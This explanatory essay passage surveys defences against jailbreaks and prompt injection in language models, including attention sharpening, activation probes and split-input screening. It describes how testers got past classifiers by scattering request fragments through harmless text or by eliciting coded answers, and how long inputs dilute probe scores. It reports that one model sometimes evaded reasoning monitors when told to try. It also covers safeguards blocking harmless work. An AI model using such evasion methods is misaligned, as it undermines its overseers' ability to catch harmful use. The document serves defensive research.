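Monitoring attention, in people or in models, is easiest when someone knows in advance where it should go. The engineers who design a driver monitor know where the road is, and the developer of an agent knows which text contains the user's instruction. The location of an unexpected tumour on a scan isn't known until someone finds it, and a harmful request hidden in a long prompt poses the same problem.

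## Can models be protected in ways that people cannot?

People whose work depends on noticing things supplement their attention with second readers, checklists and rules against interruption, and researchers have measured how well some of these work.

In 2008 Paul Taylor and Henry Potts combined studies of breast screening in which two radiologists read each mammogram instead of one. When the radiologists had a procedure for settling disagreements, double reading raised the odds of finding a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of calling a woman back for more tests by 4% to 8%. Both radiologists were looking for the same thing, so the second reading probably did more to catch lapses than to reveal abnormalities that neither expected. To catch unexpected problems, Hults and colleagues recommend a reviewer with a different task.

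The evidence on checklists is mixed. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, but they compared each hospital only with its own earlier results. David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, a drop that could be due to chance.

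Interruptions are easier to reduce than to eliminate. In 2010 Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving out medicines and found that each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures and 13% more clinical errors. In a later trial, nurses wore "do not interrupt" vests as part of a wider programme. Interruptions unrelated to the medicines fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses, but only 48% of the nurses wanted the programme to become hospital policy.

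All three protections have counterparts for language models, and none requires access to a model's internals. A second model can act as a second reader, as in Shin's experiment, where one recovered every finding that GPT-4o mini had omitted. OpenAI gives its agents something like a checklist, a policy that lists when they must stop and ask the user, such as before some purchases. In simulated office work designed to provoke mistakes, OpenAI found that this policy lowered the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, which already made far fewer mistakes, it lowered the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Screening a request separately from the text around it is the counterpart of a rule against interruption.

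Developers can also change how a model's attention heads divide their weight, and they can read its activations before it answers, neither of which is possible with a radiologist at work.

### Sharpening a model's attention

Hu and colleagues designed a defence called Attention Sharpening to reverse the loss of attention they had measured during attacks. It divides each attention score by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

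weight_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

When T is 1, this is the usual formula. When T is below 1, the gaps between scores widen, and the tokens with the highest scores get more of the weight. The method redistributes weight only among the input tokens. Their combined share stays the same, so the input takes no weight from the answer the model has written so far.

In the earlier example, a 20-token request has scores 2 higher than those of 10,000 other tokens and normally gets about 1.5% of the head's weight. With a T of 0.3, its lead grows from 2 to about 6.7 and its share rises to 61%.

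However, sharpening increases the share of whatever already scores highest, which may not be the request. If the request's scores were 2 *lower* than the rest, sharpening would reduce its share from about 0.03% to less than 0.001%. Even one conspicuous token in the attacker's text could cancel the benefit. If a single added token scored 4 above the ordinary text, sharpening would raise that token's share from 0.5% to 96% and leave the request with about 2%.

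Hu and colleagues tested the defence on four small models from 2023 and 2024, choosing a temperature for each. They used only attacks that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without a defence is 1.00 by design. To measure response quality, they had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 805 ordinary prompts with an older model's answers. The table shows the averages for this defence and two existing ones.

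| Defence | Attack success rate | Response quality | Extra computation | Needs internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 83.2 | – | – |
| Attention Sharpening | 0.51 | 80.7 | None | Yes |
| Token Highlighter | 0.48 | 82.9 | Slightly more time, more memory | Yes |
| SmoothLLM | 0.29 | 66.1 | 20 times as much | No |

Token Highlighter finds the tokens that do most to make the model comply and scales down the vectors that represent them. SmoothLLM makes 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers to them.

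Attention Sharpening stopped about half of the attacks with a small loss in quality, but it did no better on average than Token Highlighter. The attack success rate against it ranged from 0.28 on Gemma2-9B to 0.75 on Mistral-7B. SmoothLLM stopped the most attacks but did the most damage to ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues had meant to compare the defences at similar attack success rates, but even the mildest setting of SmoothLLM they tried was much stricter than the other two defences, so a milder setting might have done less damage.

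Two opposite explanations have been proposed for why sharpening a model's attention could work. The model's attention may concentrate on the harmful request, which triggers a refusal. Or it may concentrate on the surrounding text, so that the model overlooks the request and writes something harmless. Both outcomes count as failed attacks, so the lower success rate does not confirm that the attacks had succeeded because the model lost attention. Counting refusals separately from answers that miss the point would help to distinguish the two explanations.

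A third possibility is that any change to a model breaks attacks tuned to the unchanged version. To test this, Hu and colleagues let an attack program tune its added text against the sharpened models. Average attack success was 0.42 without sharpening, 0.34 at T = 0.4 and 0.23 at T = 0.2, so the defence does more than break old attacks. Most of the benefit went to the more vulnerable models. Success fell from 0.63 to 0.11 on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.11 to 0.09 on Llama 3.1 8B.

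None of these tests used very long inputs. The program added only 60 tokens, and the many-shot attacks in the main comparison contained eight examples because memory was limited. Whether sharpening would help against 10,000 tokens of harmless text can therefore still only be estimated by calculation.

### Probes in commercial systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have described using internal defences, which read a model's activations without changing its attention. Reading the activations adds little computation because the model has to produce them anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

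One system protects Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Testers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. The new system therefore evaluates each answer together with the input that led to it. A probe checks every exchange while Claude is writing and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a second classifier. The final score combines the results from the probe and the classifier.

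The probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that they use partly different evidence. The probe is therefore a useful second check, since it is based on what happens inside Claude, while the classifier is based only on the text.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal and used about a fortieth of the computation that one large classifier would need to read every exchange. Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

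That was the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities among the four systems that Anthropic compared, but one vulnerability is too few to rank them. At the previous design's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 in the same number of attempts. That design had no probe. The large fall in cost is much better established than any gain in security.

OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its models in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it.

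Companies also monitor what models write in their reasoning, but this has become less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when told to try. OpenAI concluded that developers need additional ways to check models.

### Do probes work on long inputs?

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens. Google has tested far longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on requests surrounded by entire codebases. The harmless inputs of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares several probes with two Gemini models from 2025 used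 as text classifiers.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Probe, weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
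| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails on long inputs because harmless tokens dilute the average score. Suppose it gives each of 50 harmful tokens a score of 10 and every other token a score of −1, and that an average above 0 triggers an alarm. In a 100-token prompt the average is 4.5, and the alarm goes off. In a 100,000-token prompt the average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless text. The second probe learns to give important tokens more weight, using a softmax separate from the model's attention heads. Its weights also sum to one, and it too missed most of the long attacks.

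Dilution is thus a proven problem for some detectors, whether or not it affects a model's refusals. Kramár and colleagues largely solved it by scoring every run of ten tokens and keeping only the highest score. In the example, a run inside the harmful passage scores 10 no matter how much text surrounds it.

Checking a long input window by window creates many chances for a false alarm. An input of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows of ten tokens. If mistakes were independent, a detector could wrongly flag no more than about one window in seven million to keep false alarms to 1.2% of such inputs. Relying on the highest-scoring single tokens is riskier still, because one odd token can set off the alarm. Training on long inputs worked about as well as using windows but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

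Long inputs were easier to handle than disguised requests. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and 26% of those that developed over several turns of conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better but still missed 21% and 14%. Searching every window helps find a request surrounded by harmless text, but it doesn't help if a story makes the request itself look harmless.

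When the probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination again made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. In a separate comparison, a probe paired with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

### Screening a long input in pieces

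A developer who can't read activations can apply a similar idea to the text by splitting a long input into pieces and running a separate classifier on each one. Erase-Check, an older defence that Hu and colleagues describe, similarly checks both the whole prompt and shorter versions with some tokens deleted.

If the classifier starts afresh with each piece of text, earlier pieces can't affect its judgment. A person who has read 300 pages of a novel can't forget them before judging page 301, so a human version would need a new reader for every page. Google's ten-token windows isolate text less fully, because each token's activations already contain information from earlier tokens. An opening that presents everything as fiction could still affect the scores of a much later request.

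Screening text in pieces has the opposite weakness to averaging. It can find a whole harmful request in any amount of harmless text, but it may miss one split between distant passages, because no single piece looks harmful. Larger or overlapping pieces help only when the fragments are close together. Anthropic's system also checks the answer, which gives it another chance to detect such a request. Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to respond, because it tended to put the fragments back together.

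### Training against attacks

Warning people about a specific unexpected thing helps them notice it, but knowing about inattentional blindness in general does little to help them notice others. A similar question for models is whether training on some attacks protects them against others.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to defeat earlier models, which probably exaggerates the difference. But half the prompts in those tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns.

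Training also improved resistance to prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This version of Astra had its safeguards on, so training may not account for all of the improvement. The results also cover many kinds of attack, and OpenAI does not report separately how much training helped against distraction.

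### What these defences cost

Stricter defences stop more legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", the practice of deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

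A refusal is less of a problem if the user can get help elsewhere. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, an older model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1.

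OpenAI made a similar choice. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that they could hinder harmless users, and it let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. For Astra, it warned that the checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

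Defences against prompt injection can also block attacks that the model would have ignored. Qin and colleagues designed BASIS to reduce this kind of needless refusal.

Probes add almost no compute to running a model, but a complete monitoring system can require a lot. OpenAI checks for unauthorised actions whenever Astra uses tools, and says this comes at a "significant compute cost". Attackers can also adapt to internal monitors, so developers have to keep testing and retraining them.

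The remaining limitation is that some protections require access to the model's internals. A hospital can introduce a checklist without knowing anything about its surgeons' brains, and a company that rents a model over the internet can screen inputs with its own classifier. But only someone who runs the model can sharpen its attention, read its activations, or use attention-based detectors or the detector that Yin and colleagues built from signals of harm that survive an attack. Customers of a closed model have to rely on its developer for these protections. Those who run an open model can add them, but an attacker can remove them from another copy.
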